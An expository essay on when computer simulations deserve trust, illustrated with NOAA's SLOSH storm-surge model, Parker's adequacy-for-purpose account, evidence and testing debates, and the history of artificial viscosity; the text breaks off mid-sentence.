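# Adequacy for Purpose: When a Simulation Deserves Trust

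## What a simulation is and why truth is the wrong test for it

A computer simulation is a program that steps a model of a real system, called its target, through time or through a range of cases so that people can learn about the target. Simulation began in meteorology and nuclear physics just after the Second World War, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computer Simulations in Science* (2013) lists astrophysics, economics, epidemiology and medicine among the fields that now use it. People usually simulate a target because they cannot observe it or experiment on it directly. Next week's weather has not happened yet, and nobody can flood a city to see where the water goes. This also makes a simulation hard to check, but forecasters, engineers and regulators still have to decide when to act on one.

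Many philosophers and scientists now judge a simulation by whether it can do a particular job. They reject the natural standard of truth, which is to trust a simulation as far as it copies its target, because they hold that every simulation departs from its target in ways its makers know about. The reasons are easiest to see by following a single simulation from its theory to its output.

### From fluid theory to a flood map

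A storm surge is the rise in water above the normal tide caused by a storm. Hurricane Camille raised one of about 24 feet near Gulfport, Mississippi, in 1969. The US National Weather Service forecasts surges with a program called SLOSH (Sea, Lake, and Overland Surges from Hurricanes). *SLOSH* (1992), a technical report from the service's parent agency, the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), explains how the program works. The program is still in use. The service's *Probabilistic Tropical Cyclone Storm Surge (P-Surge) Model Upgrade* (2026) describes a forecasting system that runs SLOSH many times, varying the storm around the official hurricane forecast.

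The theory is ordinary physics: water keeps its mass and obeys Newton's laws. In SLOSH this becomes three equations. The first says that

∂h/∂t = −(∂U/∂x + ∂V/∂y)

where h is the height of the water surface above a fixed level, and U and V are the amounts of water flowing in the two horizontal directions, added up from the sea floor to the surface. If more water leaves a place than enters it, the level there drops. The other two equations give the changes in U and V under gravity, the Earth's rotation, friction with the bottom, wind and air pressure.

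Falsehood is already present at this stage, in the form of idealisation: a simplification that the modellers know to be untrue of the target. Adding up the flow from floor to surface discards any difference between deep and shallow currents. The modellers also dropped the terms by which moving water carries its own momentum along. Their hurricane starts as a perfectly round vortex in which the wind speed at distance r from the centre is

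V(r) = V_R × 2Rr / (R² + r²)

with R the distance at which the wind peaks and V_R the peak speed. They then adjust it for the storm's forward motion. No hurricane has quite this shape, but a forecaster can specify this one with a track, a size and a pressure difference, which are about all that anyone knows a day ahead. The 1992 version also left out rain, normal river flow and individual waves, and treated the tide as something to add afterwards. Some of those gaps have since closed: NOAA's *Probabilistic Storm Surge (P-Surge) Upgraded to Version 3.1* (2025) describes a system that accounts for tide and waves as well as surge.

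A computer cannot work with a continuous sea, so the modellers cut the coast into grid cells and the storm into time steps. When water first enters a dry cell, for instance, the first equation turns into a piece of bookkeeping:

new height = old height − (Δt/Δs) × (U_east − U_west + V_north − V_south)

where Δt is the time step, Δs the width of the cell, and each flow is the average of the values at the two corners on that side. The program no longer solves the original equation. It approximates it, and the approximation has costs. Each cell has a single ground level and a flat water surface, so the simulated coast is a staircase. Glahn, Taylor and colleagues, in *The Role of the SLOSH Model in National Weather Service Storm Surge*, put the cells at the order of kilometres and call this a gross simplification of real land. The grid that the service introduced for Puerto Rico in 2026 comes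 down to about 400 metres at the shoreline. A levee or canal narrower than a cell vanishes unless someone puts it back by a special rule, as the SLOSH team did for the important ones.

A parameterisation is a simplified formula for processes too small or complex to simulate directly. Wind drags on water through ripples, spray and breaking crests, which are too small for any practical grid, so surge models parameterise their combined effect. SLOSH calculates the wind's drag by multiplying a drag coefficient, the ratio of air density to water density, and the square of the wind speed. It sets the product of the coefficient and the density ratio at 3 × 10⁻⁶ for every storm and coast. NOAA concedes that the true coefficient may well depend on the storm, the wind speed and the shape of the basin, which matters because the computed surge rises almost in proportion to the coefficient. An idealisation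 can also make a parameterisation necessary. The ADCIRC wiki's *Typical ADCIRC Parameter Selections*, a guide for users of another surge program, points out that a two-dimensional model contains no velocity near the sea bed, which leaves the right value for bottom drag ambiguous.

The figure of 3 × 10⁻⁶ came from tuning, or adjusting uncertain parameters until a simulation's output matches chosen observations. The team compared computed surges with high-water marks from 43 past hurricanes and picked the value that fitted best overall, with a standard error of 1.6 feet. Those marks included some water that breaking waves had piled up, and the equations contain no breaking waves, so the figure, though nominally about wind, also accounts for some of the waves' effect. The team refused to tune the coefficients storm by storm because, they wrote, this would have given an excellent match for each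 storm with no guarantee for the next one.

The last source of error is rounding. A computer keeps a limited number of digits, so nearly every operation loses a little precision, and even the order in which it adds three numbers can change the last digit of the sum. The same program can therefore give different results on a different machine or with a different compiler, which is why the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that "a simulation", strictly speaking, means one implementation on one computer. In a surge forecast, rounding error is normally trivial compared with the error from an uncertain drag coefficient, but in a weather model small differences grow, and two runs that start almost identically can show different weather within a couple of weeks.

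The simulation's final output is a map of the highest water in each cell, which emergency managers use to decide whom to evacuate. The map can be good even when parts of the model behind it are poor. The friction coefficients in the SLOSH wind model have no physical basis, and NOAA says that its computed winds frequently disagree with measured ones. The team tolerated this because the errors offset each other. More friction weakens the winds but also turns them further inward, which piles up more water under the storm. In one test, the team compared two versions of a storm whose wind stress differed by a factor of about 1.5, and the surge on the open coast differed by only 17%.

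### Verification and validation

Verification, one of the two checks modellers make on a simulation, tests whether the program solves the model's equations closely enough. This means confirming that the code carries out the intended procedure and that the procedure comes close to the equations' true solution. The usual method is to compare the program's results with special cases that can be solved by hand. Noble and Hendrickson, in *Calibration of a Hurricane Storm Surge Program*, did this for a surge model meant for the design of nuclear power plants, before fitting its wind-drag and other coefficients to field data. Most cases of interest can't be solved by hand, which is why they need a simulation. For these, the modeller can shrink the cells and time steps and check whether the results converge.

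Validation tests whether the model represents its target well enough for the intended use, and it requires observations. (Usage varies. The SLOSH report compares the program with real hurricanes in a chapter headed "Verification".) The team compared SLOSH with 570 water-level observations from 13 hurricanes in nine coastal areas and found it generally within about 20% for significant surges. That figure applies when the modeller knows the storm's track, size and strength as well as anyone could reconstruct them afterwards. In a live forecast, the predicted landfall can be wrong by tens of miles even in the last 12 to 24 hours. Glahn and colleagues note that high-water marks less than a mile apart often differ by 20%, as much as the model error they are used to measure, and that people tend to collect them where the water was high.

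Validation is usually harder than verification. Babuška and Oden (2006), in *The Reliability of Computer Predictions*, argue that engineers can verify a program with a high degree of confidence and that validation is the main bottleneck. The philosopher Eric Winsberg doubts that the two separate so cleanly. Modellers often choose equations as a compromise between what describes the target and what a computer can handle, and sometimes choose them so that one error cancels another. In such cases the equations and the numerical method can be justified only together.

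Computer scientists use "verification" in a stricter sense. Formal verification is a mathematical proof that a system meets a specification, relative to a model of that system and its surroundings. Checking a simulation's numerics normally gives only a series of agreements, from which people infer that other runs are close too. A formal proof might show that a surge program cannot report a negative water depth in any run, including runs nobody has tried. But that is a fact about the program, and it would not establish that the reported depths match those in Lake Pontchartrain.

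An expert can't skip all this by inspecting the calculation, and the philosopher Paul Humphreys gave the standard reason. A process is epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not then know everything about it that bears on whether to believe its result. Many things are opaque to somebody in this sense, but Humphreys made the stronger claim that simulations are essentially opaque to humans, meaning that we could not know all the relevant steps given the kind of creatures we are. For one stretch of coast, the surge system may run several thousand simulated storms, each updating every cell at every time step. John Symons and Jack Horner add that a typical scientific program has more than 10⁸ possible paths through its code, far too many to test each one.

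Juan Durán and Nico Formanek reply that users don't need to see how a process works internally to trust it. It is enough that the process mostly gives trustworthy results and that there are good outward signs of its reliability, such as tested methods and competent experts. Ramón Alvarado objects that opacity is most harmful when someone needs to know how a process fails, which its success rate doesn't show. Both sides give weight to tests of the output, so it matters a great deal what those tests can establish.

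### Why a good fit does not prove a model

The classic answer comes from *Verification, Validation, and Confirmation of Numerical Models in the Earth Sciences* (Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz, 1994). At the time, American agencies were using groundwater models to argue that a proposed nuclear waste repository at Yucca Mountain, Nevada, would be safe, and were calling those models validated. The US Department of Energy defined validation as determining that a model "indeed reflects the behavior of the real world", which the paper argues nobody can do.

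Its first premise is that proof requires a closed system, such as mathematics can offer, where the statement covers everything that bears on the outcome. It gives the example of an open system in which a person promises to stay at home and revise a paper if it rains, but is out when it rains because of a death in the family. The promise was sincere but incomplete, and models of natural systems are always incomplete in this way. A groundwater model needs the permeability of rock at every point, but geologists have samples from only a few boreholes, taken at a much smaller scale than the model's cells, and sampling everywhere would mean mining out the site.

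When such a model disagrees with observations, something in it is wrong, though the modeller may not be able to tell what. Oreskes and colleagues say agreement is harder to interpret, because several different models can produce the same output and two errors can cancel unnoticed. Concluding that a model is true because its predictions came out right is the fallacy of affirming the consequent. If someone stays home to revise whenever it rains, finding them at home revising doesn't show that it is raining. Oreskes and colleagues worry about offsetting errors that nobody knows of. SLOSH is a mild case, since its makers knew about the offsetting errors in its winds and relied on them.

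Tuning weakens the evidence further. Some hydrologists split their data, tuned the model on the first part and checked it against the second. According to the paper, the fit to the second part was almost always poor enough that they adjusted the parameters again, which turned the check into more tuning. A model that fits only because people keep adjusting it has, in the paper's phrase, "forced empirical adequacy".

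Even a genuine fit to past data does not guarantee accurate forecasts. An input error too small to show up in twenty years of records can grow large over a thousand years, and the system itself can change. One review covered five audits in which hydrologists checked the forecasts of models that had matched past data. None of the models had predicted the future accurately. Sometimes the modellers had misunderstood the system, and sometimes conditions had changed in ways they had not foreseen.

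Oreskes and colleagues conclude that observations can confirm a model only partly and by degrees, and that models are mainly useful for guiding further study and challenging what people already believe. Not everyone accepted this, and Rykiel (1996), writing about ecology, found some authors who called validation essential, some who called it impossible, and others who thought models could only be invalidated. Some of this disagreement is about what "validation" means, because "good enough for the intended use" is a much weaker standard than the Department of Energy's definition.

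The logical part of the argument also applies to all of science, since by the paper's own account nobody can verify any scientific hypothesis. The point about closed systems therefore gives no special reason to distrust simulations. The points about tuning and about the future do give such a reason, because they concern things that modellers do routinely and other scientists do less. They also come with evidence, though five groundwater audits are a small sample and "accurately" sets a high standard.

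### What "confirming the model" gets wrong

The philosopher of science Wendy Parker accepts the warning against overconfidence but thinks it doesn't go far enough. Oreskes and colleagues still treat a model as a complicated hypothesis that good results partly confirm. Parker (2020), in *Model Evaluation*, replies that such confirmation is usually the wrong goal. On some accounts a model is a structure or an object, so it cannot be true or false. If it is a hypothesis, its makers generally know from the outset that it is false, just as the Weather Service already knew that hurricanes are not perfectly round. More evidence cannot gradually make such a hypothesis probable.

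Parker also sees a practical danger in taking a good fit to confirm the model as a whole, because people then start to trust its other results, including some that the known simplifications have distorted. This could happen with SLOSH. One comparison found that its winds were very similar to observed winds in the region of highest wind in six of seven storms. But far from the centre of the 1949 hurricane that crossed Lake Okeechobee in Florida, the measured winds were generally stronger than the computed ones. This difference hardly affects the peak surge near the storm's core, but it would matter a good deal to someone who had heard that the model was confirmed and used its winds to decide when to close a bridge fifty miles away.

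Parker suggests testing something narrower: whether the model resembles its target in particular respects, whether some assumption still in doubt is roughly right, or whether the model is fit for a given purpose. She goes on to develop the last idea. Oreskes and colleagues had already criticized a version of it from a Sandia National Laboratories report, which proposed that a model for Yucca Mountain need only be adequate for showing compliance with federal regulations. They replied that this left open whether the regulations were adequate.

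Test results are still useful. About 16 hours before Hurricane Katrina reached land in 2005, SLOSH runs prompted the National Hurricane Center to warn of surges of 18 to 22 feet, and locally as high as 28. Surges of 26 to 28 feet followed. This success could not show that the equations were true, because the people who wrote them knew they were not. It might support the next surge forecast for Louisiana, but it is less clear how much it supports one for New England. Researchers did not take that support for granted. *The Effect of the Surface Wind Field Representation* used historical storms to check the 20% figure in four regions of the northeastern United States. The remaining questions are what a good result is evidence for, if not the truth of the model, and how far from the original test it still counts.

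## What adequacy for a purpose means and how it is argued for

A simulation's good results can show that people can rely on it for a particular job, even though they may not show that its equations are true. Modellers held this view long before philosophers worked out its details. Parker lists the ecologist Hal Caswell, writing in 1976, among its early advocates. Weil (1983), in *What is an Adequate Model?*, defended it after nearly twenty years as a model builder and management consultant. Weil argued that any fixed standard of statistical fit will be too high for some decisions and too low for others. For Weil, a model is good enough when it suits the job and the people who have to act on its results, and the most important judges are the client's senior decision makers.

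This treats whether the client trusts a model and whether the model leads to good decisions as one question, but a client can be fully confident in a model that leads to bad decisions. Weil partly guarded against that by also requiring the decisions to be correct. Under Parker's definitions, persuading the client doesn't count toward adequacy unless persuasion is the goal.

### Success once and success reliably

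Parker treats a model as a tool and a purpose as someone's goal in using it. Usually the goal is to predict, explain or teach something. Even when the goal is practical, such as protecting a town from floods, the model normally helps by supplying knowledge. The evaluator first has to decide what would count as success. Someone who wants to predict a surge may want only the right number, or may also want the model to reach it for roughly the right reasons, which is harder.

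There are then two ways for a model to be adequate:

A model M is adequate for a purpose P in an instance of use I if and only if using M in I achieves P.

A model M is adequate for purpose P in a context of use C if and only if people who use M in instances of type C are very likely to achieve P.

A context of use is a type of user, a method and a range of circumstances. Parker's own example is a storm surge model. Its developers want forecasters at the National Hurricane Center to be able to predict whether the water at certain places will pass preset danger levels within the next 48 hours. The forecasters follow a standard procedure, in a climate like today's and without power cuts. If the model is adequate in that context, they will very probably get the answer right whenever they use it that way. (Real surge forecasts give probabilities, which are harder to score, so Parker simplifies.)

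A model can be adequate in an instance by luck, as when two large errors cancel during one hurricane and the forecast comes out right. Parker wrote in 2011 that accidental success didn't count, but the newer definition allows it. Luck is a much less plausible explanation for adequacy in a context of use, if the context covers more than a handful of cases. A model that almost always works probably has some property that makes it work. Adequacy in a context also depends on what would happen if the model were used in that context, so a model can have it even if nobody ever uses the model that way.

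A model is either adequate for a purpose or not, but many purposes can be achieved to different degrees. For these purposes, Parker ranks the possible achievements from the minimum that would be acceptable to the most that anyone wants. The higher the achievement a model is adequate for, the fitter it is for the purpose. For example, a surge model that reliably predicts surge heights to within half a metre is fitter for prediction than one that is reliable only to within a metre.

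### Why the target is only part of the problem

For Parker, adequacy is a relation between a model and five other things: the target, the user, the method, the circumstances and the goal. On the older view, a good model is one that matches its target. Parker calls the five things together a problem space, and an adequate model is a solution to that problem. A delicate laboratory model can match its target well and still be useless in a building that vibrates. A set of equations can be very accurate but too complicated for its users to find the explanation they wanted.

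The parts also affect one another. Suppose forecasters usually start their model from slightly wrong measurements, and one of the model's simplifications makes that particular error grow, so the forecasts are poor. If they estimated the starting conditions differently, the same simplification might do no harm. The best way to represent the atmosphere therefore depends on how forecasters measure it.

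In *Scientific Models and Decision-Making*, Winsberg and Harvard compare models to subway maps. Passengers don't mind that the map shows a curved tunnel as a straight line or gets the distances wrong, but they would mind if it showed two nearby stations as a single dot, because they would try to change trains there.

The Dutch government faced a problem of this kind in the Rhine delta, where it had to plan for flood protection and fresh water through the end of the century without knowing how much the climate would change. Haasnoot, van Deursen and colleagues (2014), in *Fit for purpose?*, wanted to compare adaptation pathways, which are sequences of policy actions, across many possible futures. This required many runs within a five-year planning programme, so they built a fast, simplified model of the delta's water system and its links to flooding, drought and damage. The model had to be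 accurate enough to screen and rank policies, but they could tolerate errors too small to affect that decision. Planners could then use a more complex model to study the remaining options in detail. Parker notes that the team also valued the fast model because policymakers and other interested parties could follow it and change it as they worked, an advantage separate from its accuracy.

### A worked example

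An invented case shows how much adequacy can differ from accuracy. A coastal town's surge model computes water levels that are on average 0.4 m too high. The random scatter around that constant error follows a normal (bell-shaped) curve with a standard deviation of 0.1 m and is independent from one run to the next.

The town first wants to predict the peak water level to within 0.2 m. For this to work, the scatter must happen to pull the result down by at least 0.2 m, or two standard deviations, and by no more than 0.6 m, or six. The chance of that is

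Φ(−2) − Φ(−6) ≈ 0.023

where Φ(z) is the probability that a normally distributed quantity falls below the point z standard deviations above its mean. The town's forecasters will succeed about 2% of the time, so the model is plainly inadequate for this purpose.

The town's engineers then use the same model to choose between two flood barriers. In reality, barrier A would keep the peak 0.5 m lower than barrier B. They run the model once with each and subtract:

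computed gap = (true level with B + 0.4 + e_B) − (true level with A + 0.4 + e_A) = 0.5 + e_B − e_A

where e_A and e_B are the random errors in the two runs. The 0.4 m appears in both runs and cancels. The remaining scatter has a standard deviation of √(0.1² + 0.1²), or about 0.14 m, and the engineers choose wrongly only if it outweighs the true gap of 0.5 m. This happens about once in 5,000 times.

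A change of method would also make the forecast accurate enough. If the forecasters learn of the constant error and subtract 0.4 m from every result, they come within 0.2 m about 95% of the time with the same program on the same coast. Forecasters who don't make the correction can still use the model for a purpose that needs less accuracy, because they come within 0.6 m about 98% of the time, though within 0.5 m only 84%.

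The barrier comparison depends on the two runs sharing the error. That is plausible if the error comes from the wind. But suppose it comes from how the program handles water flowing through gates, and only barrier A has gates. Then the 0.4 m error affects only the runs with A, the computed gap shrinks to 0.1 m on average, and the engineers pick the better barrier only about 76% of the time. To trust the comparison, they need to know something about where the error comes from, or to have tested the model on similar comparisons.

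### Evidence for a claim of adequacy

An evaluator therefore tests the claim that a particular model is adequate for a particular purpose in a particular context. Some evidence comes from how the model is built. Parker's example is a climate model with a "slab" ocean, which has no currents. An evaluator can tell without running the model that it is inadequate for studying how currents will change as greenhouse gases build up.

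Knowledge of construction can also support a model that looks hopeless on its results. Winsberg and Harvard describe one that treats the Earth as a plain ball in sunlight and sets the incoming energy equal to the outgoing energy:

(1 − α) πR² S₀ = 4πR² σT⁴

Here α is the share of sunlight that the Earth reflects, R its radius, S₀ the strength of the sunlight (1,368 watts per square metre), σ a physical constant and T the temperature. With α at about 0.3, this gives −18 °C, but the true average is about 15 °C. An error of 33 degrees rules out using the model to forecast. Winsberg and Harvard argue that the model is still adequate for explaining why the Earth settles at a steady temperature rather than heating up indefinitely. A planet gives off more energy as it warms, until it emits as much as it absorbs. The processes that the model leaves out change the temperature at which this happens,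 but not the reason it happens.

Winsberg and Harvard show how easily people carry a model from a purpose like this to one it can't serve. In May 2020 the biologist Carl Bergstrom and the biostatistician Natalie Dean warned in the *New York Times* against letting Covid-19 spread until enough people were immune. They drew on a simple epidemic model that sorts people into susceptible, infectious and removed, and assumes that everyone mixes evenly. If each case at first infects R₀ others, the epidemic starts to shrink once a share 1 − 1/R₀ of the population is immune, or two-thirds if R₀ is 3. Infections continue past that point because many people are still infectious. Winsberg and Harvard accept the model as an explanation of both facts. They object to the article's chart, which gave the process a timescale in days, and to Bergstrom's earlier estimate, from a slightly extended model, that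 a 30-day lockdown would cut the share of people infected from 90% to 70%. Real populations mix unevenly, and epidemics vary with the seasons. The objection is convincing for these figures but weaker against the general warning that many people would die, which needs much less precision.

Evaluators can also test the parts of a model separately. In some engineering work, they decide in advance how well each part must perform, based on the purpose of the whole model. For example, one part's output might have to stay within 5% of measured values. This works best when the parts don't depend much on one another.

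The most straightforward evidence comes from using the model for the purpose itself and seeing how often it succeeds. Weather forecasters can do this nearly every day, but rarer events provide few test cases. NOAA compared SLOSH with 13 hurricanes. A model that succeeds only 80% of the time still has about a 1 in 18 chance of getting all 13 cases right, so even a perfect record over 13 cases can't establish high reliability. Ruling out a reliability below 95%, with the usual 5% risk of error, would take 59 successes in a row. This assumes that the cases are independent and typical of the context. If they were unusually easy, the record is weaker evidence.

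Often nobody can run such a test, or wants to. Parker's example is a model of how radioactive material would spread from a damaged reactor. The operators don't want to wait for an accident to find out whether the model works. They can check it indirectly, against the spread of other substances in other places, but if those places are flat and the reactor stands among hills, good results will be only weak evidence that the model is adequate for the reactor. It is often hard to say how much success in one setting counts in another.

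Kadowaki (2022), in *Challenges in the Epistemology of Large-Scale Simulation*, argues that even direct tests face a version of this difficulty. A tester checks a few cases and generalises to the whole context, which makes sense only if the cases in that context are physically alike. Physicists once had excellent evidence for Newton's laws, all of it from objects moving far below the speed of light. They had no reason to think that objects moving close to the speed of light were a different kind of case, but Newton's laws fail for them. Kadowaki thinks arguments from construction depend on the same assumption, since only earlier tests show which features of a model matter.

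As a remedy, Kadowaki draws on simulations of galaxy formation to propose that a scientific community build many overlapping models. If two simulations of the same process use different numerical methods and disagree, at least one of them is inadequate. If they agree in some conditions but not in others, that may be a sign that modellers should treat those conditions separately. Kadowaki admits that this approach won't necessarily reveal a hidden boundary. All the models may share the same mistake, as everyone's mechanics did before Einstein.

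In practice, people combine several kinds of evidence. Haasnoot and colleagues wrote yes-or-no questions based on how accurate their model had to be for its purpose. They looked at which variables it contained and how fast it ran, and compared its results with observations and with more complex models. For the part that calculated how water spreads through the delta, they checked whether it put the levels of certain important lakes in past years on the correct side of the threshold at which serious damage begins. They could not test the long-term policy predictions directly, because at most one of the climate scenarios will happen, so they asked experts and stakeholders whether the model responded sensibly to interventions, such as whether changes to the dikes reduced flood damage by a believable amount. The experts' sense of what is plausible is the weakest of this evidence, because a model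 can match their expectations and share their errors. Parker also points out that the team never explained why "yes" answers to these questions were enough.

### How much a test result should count

Two schools of thought about evidence offer help with that last step. Bayesians treat confidence as a probability and update it according to how much better one hypothesis predicts the evidence than its rival does:

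odds after the test = odds before × P(result if adequate) / P(result if inadequate)

Suppose an evaluator starts out 50% confident that a model is adequate for its purpose. The model then passes a test that 95% of adequate models and 80% of inadequate ones would pass. The evaluator's confidence rises only to about 54%. If just 10% of inadequate models would pass, it rises to about 90%.

The philosopher Deborah Mayo's severe-testing approach does not use a starting probability. On her account, passing a test supports a claim only if the claim would very probably have failed the test had it been false. A test that 80% of inadequate models pass is not severe, so passing it gives almost no support to the claim that a model is adequate. Mayo's standard is useful when a modeller has tuned a program to the same data used to test it, because the program would then probably fit those data well even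 if it were no use for new cases. Bayesians can reach the same conclusion, and they have a rule for combining many weak pieces of evidence, but they need numbers that modellers rarely have. In the work that Parker surveys, people mostly follow the Bayesian pattern informally, without calculating anything.

Compensating errors complicate evaluation for both schools. If a model is an accurate copy of its target, every part of it should fit good observations closely. If it is only adequate for predicting, say, peak surge, there are at least two possible reasons. Its errors in wind, friction and depth might all be small, or they might be large and reliably offset one another. The evaluator has to assume which is true before deciding how closely the computed wind should match the measured wind. The model has to be judged partly as a whole, and sometimes together with corrections its users apply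 afterwards.

The Bayesian rule makes the difficulty precise. Suppose an evaluator finds a large error in the computed wind. They give this result a probability of 5% if the model works by keeping its errors small, 90% if it works by cancellation, and 50% if it is inadequate. If they previously thought the two ways of working equally likely, the probability of the result for an adequate model is the average of 5% and 90%, or 47.5%. This is close to the 50% for an inadequate model, so the wind error is almost no evidence about whether the model is adequate. But it is strong evidence about how the model works if it is adequate, raising the probability of cancellation from 50% to about 95%. If the evaluator had instead thought small errors nine times as likely as cancellation, the same finding would have lowered their confidence that the model is adequate from 50% to about 21%.

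Parker sees a benefit here, since the evaluator can learn how a model succeeds as well as whether it does. Knowing how it succeeds also helps in judging how widely it should be used, because errors that offset each other on one coast may not do so on another.

### Objections

One objection is that the view may suit engineers and forecasters but is too narrow for scientists when they want only to represent something accurately, with no further use in mind. Parker replies that accurate representation can itself be a purpose. Evaluators may also study a model's accuracy first and work out later what it is good for. The reply succeeds, but if any aim can be a purpose, calling a model "adequate for purpose" is uninformative until someone states the purpose, the users and the conditions.

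Others find it unfair to blame a model for its users' failings. A superb model might count as inadequate because someone fed it bad data or couldn't understand its output. Parker answers that it would count as inadequate only in those uses, and that this is often what people need to know. A forecasting office with imperfect methods wants to know whether it will succeed with them. The verdict also doesn't mean that the model itself should be changed. In the worked example, the forecasters did better to subtract 0.4 m than to rewrite the program.

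A more serious worry is that the view hides the value of accuracy by treating ease of use as equally important as a good match to the target. According to this objection, practical limits will fade as computers improve, and the most faithful models will serve nearly every purpose. Parker agrees that faithful models are often desirable, but replies that human understanding will stay limited however fast computers become, and that scientists today can fail because a model is too slow or too complicated, just as they can fail because it is wrong. This reply is right about any single known purpose. But accuracy also helps people who don't yet know what they will want to ask, because a model that matches its target in many respects is more likely to be adequate for a question nobody planned for.

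The philosopher Joel Katzav has questioned whether evaluators of climate models can ever gather enough evidence. In a later survey, Parker concedes that it is sometimes hard to reach confident conclusions about a model's quality, partly because observations are scarce and models are opaque.

### Who sets the bar

Evidence can't settle how probable success must be to count as "very likely". Parker lets this threshold vary with the importance of the purpose, and so with what people care about. Suppose forecasters use the invented surge model, uncorrected, on a coast with a 3 m sea wall. They will almost certainly announce a flood that doesn't come if the true peak is 2.8 m, but they will almost never miss the flood if the true peak is 3.1 m. A town that mainly fears drownings might call the model adequate, while a town where people have stopped obeying evacuation orders after too many false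 alarms might not, even though both have the same evidence.

Philosophers have argued about such cases since at least 1953, when Richard Rudner wrote that how sure scientists must be before accepting a hypothesis depends on how serious a mistake would be. A manufacturer needs only modest evidence that a batch of belt buckles is sound if the buckles will hold up trousers. Richard Jeffrey objected in 1956 that a hypothesis isn't tied to a particular set of uses. A doctor vaccinating a child and a vet vaccinating a monkey might both ask whether a polio vaccine is free of live virus, but a single verdict can't serve both.

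Claims of adequacy avoid Jeffrey's problem because they name the use. It can be true that an inspection is adequate for making trouser belts and false that the same inspection is adequate for making car seat belts. Once people have agreed on the purpose and on how reliable the result must be, whether a method meets that standard is a question of fact. Those who want to keep values out of science can accept this much. Their critics can answer that values still influence the choice of purpose and standard, and may also influence the decision about whether the evidence is good enough.

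Stating the purpose also changes how some trade-offs look. The philosophers Kevin Elliott and Daniel McKaughan discuss a method of assessing toxic chemicals that California tried out. It was far faster than the standard method but produced slightly more false positives and false negatives. Elliott and McKaughan describe this as a case where practical values may take priority over accuracy. But if the purpose is to protect people from toxic chemicals, speed is part of what makes a method adequate, because the slower method left dangerous products on sale while they waited for assessment. The method has to be both accurate enough and fast enough, and being much better than necessary in one respect doesn't make up for falling short in the other.

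Winsberg and Harvard trace value judgements further back, to the building of the model. Modellers must choose what to represent and how, and the right choice depends partly on how accurate they want the answer to be. Those choices affect which questions the model can later help answer. If the builders of an epidemic model leave out schools, nobody can use it to weigh the harm of closing them. Winsberg and Harvard conclude that modellers need ways of managing such judgements, possibly including a role for the public.

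Showing that a model is adequate for a purpose doesn't show that the purpose is a good one. A model can be adequate for demonstrating that a waste site complies with a regulation, even if the regulation is too weak to keep people safe. But under this definition people must at least say what they are using the model for, so others can object to that purpose.

All of these judgements require someone who knows both the model and its use. Bokulich and Parker (2021), in *Data models, representation and adequacy-for-purpose*, argue that data, like simulations, should be judged by their fitness for particular purposes. Scientists seldom work with raw readings. They correct and organise them into what philosophers call a data model, such as a record of past temperatures pieced together from ice cores and tree rings. Wallis, in *A challenge for adequacy-for-purpose views of data modeling*, uses the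 example of microbiome research, the study of microbial communities in places such as the human gut, to argue that adequacy can stop being a good test when the people who generate data are not the people who use them. The difficulty follows from the definition of adequacy, because a laboratory that prepares a dataset for others may not know who will use it, by what method or for what purpose, and users may not know which of the laboratory's choices matter for their question.

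A defender could reply that the dataset is or isn't adequate for each use, whether or not anyone can tell. That reply preserves the definition, but Wallis's complaint is about adequacy as a tool for evaluation, and it is not much help as a tool if neither side can apply it. The same problem can arise with simulations. A team that downloads another agency's surge program can read the code and the published test results, but unless the developers also recorded which uses they tested it for, the team will have to establish the program's adequacy again.

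## Numerical evidence for approximations known to be unrealistic

A team that takes over another agency's program also inherits its numerical techniques, some of which are deliberately unrealistic. A sanctioned approximation is a modelling technique, sometimes known to be unrealistic, that a field trusts because of its performance and the tests it has passed. The offsetting wind errors in SLOSH were confined to one program, and its makers could check their effect against past hurricanes. Sanctioned approximations are reused in other programs, often for purposes their inventors never considered, so success in one program can't justify using them everywhere.

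### Artificial viscosity

A shock wave is a thin front where the pressure, density and velocity of a gas change abruptly, as at the edge of an explosion. In air at sea level, a strong shock is less than a thousandth of a millimetre thick, so a simulation with cells a centimetre wide cannot show what happens inside it. The first shock simulations at Los Alamos, the American nuclear weapons laboratory, produced false ripples behind the front. In a real shock, friction and heat conduction turn some of the gas's kinetic energy into heat. The equations for a frictionless gas, when solved on a grid of cells, do not produce that heat, so the energy remains as ripples.

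The laboratory first dealt with this by tracking each shock separately, which required someone to keep intervening while the program ran. *Artificial Viscosity* (Margolin and Lloyd-Ronning, 2022) traces the alternative to a March 1944 letter from the physicist Rudolf Peierls to John von Neumann. Peierls suggested treating the gas as much more viscous than it really is, which would thicken the front until a grid could represent it. Robert Richtmyer worked out the details in two classified reports in 1948, and *A Method for the Numerical Calculation of Hydrodynamic Shocks* (von Neumann and Richtmyer, 1950) made the technique public.

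It adds an extra term, q, to the pressure of the gas:

q = ρ c Δx² (du/dx)²

where ρ is the density, Δx the width of a cell, du/dx the rate at which the velocity u changes with distance, and c a number that the user chooses, usually about 2. In smooth flow du/dx is small and q hardly matters. At a shock it is large.

Richtmyer chose the square so that strong and weak shocks would cover about the same number of cells. Suppose the velocity changes by Δu over n cells. Then du/dx is about Δu/(nΔx), and

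q ≈ ρ c (Δu)² / n²

The pressure jump across a strong shock is proportional to ρ(Δu)². For the artificial pressure q to match it, the number of cells n that the front covers must satisfy n² ∝ c, so n doesn't depend on Δu or Δx. With c at about 2, the front covers three or four cells. Real viscous pressure is proportional to du/dx, not its square, so it would make stronger shocks thinner, and they would soon be too thin for the grid to resolve.

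The formula is false as a description of gas. The size of q depends on the width of the cells, which is not a property of air, and with centimetre cells the front comes out tens of thousands of times too thick. Modellers can accept this because the speed of a steady shock, and the jumps in pressure and density across it, follow from the conservation of mass, momentum and energy, as William Rankine showed in 1870. Viscosity affects only the shape of the front. A front four centimetres thick is therefore acceptable for predicting when a blast will reach a building, but not for studying the inside of the front.

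This argument gave people a reason to try the technique, but their confidence came largely from using it. The 1950 paper contained no simulations. Richtmyer's second report had fewer than 20 steps of calculation, which Irene Stegun apparently did by hand. In 1955 Rolf Landshoff added a second term, proportional to du/dx, to remove an overshoot that remained at the front. Margolin and Lloyd-Ronning call Landshoff's derivation substantially incorrect but consider the accompanying simulations more than adequate to justify the term, which modellers still use.

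Users also learned where artificial viscosity fails. William Noh showed in 1987 that when a simulated shock bounces off a wall, the gas beside the wall gets too hot. If the cells vary in width, the front changes thickness as it moves, and even the jumps across it can be wrong. Users still choose the coefficients largely by trial and error. A narrower front comes with more ripples, and whether a narrow front matters more than fewer ripples depends on the purpose of the calculation.

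Margolin and Lloyd-Ronning now argue that the squared term is not a pure fiction. A cell holds an average velocity, and the average of a square is larger than the square of an average. If the velocity changes evenly across the cell,

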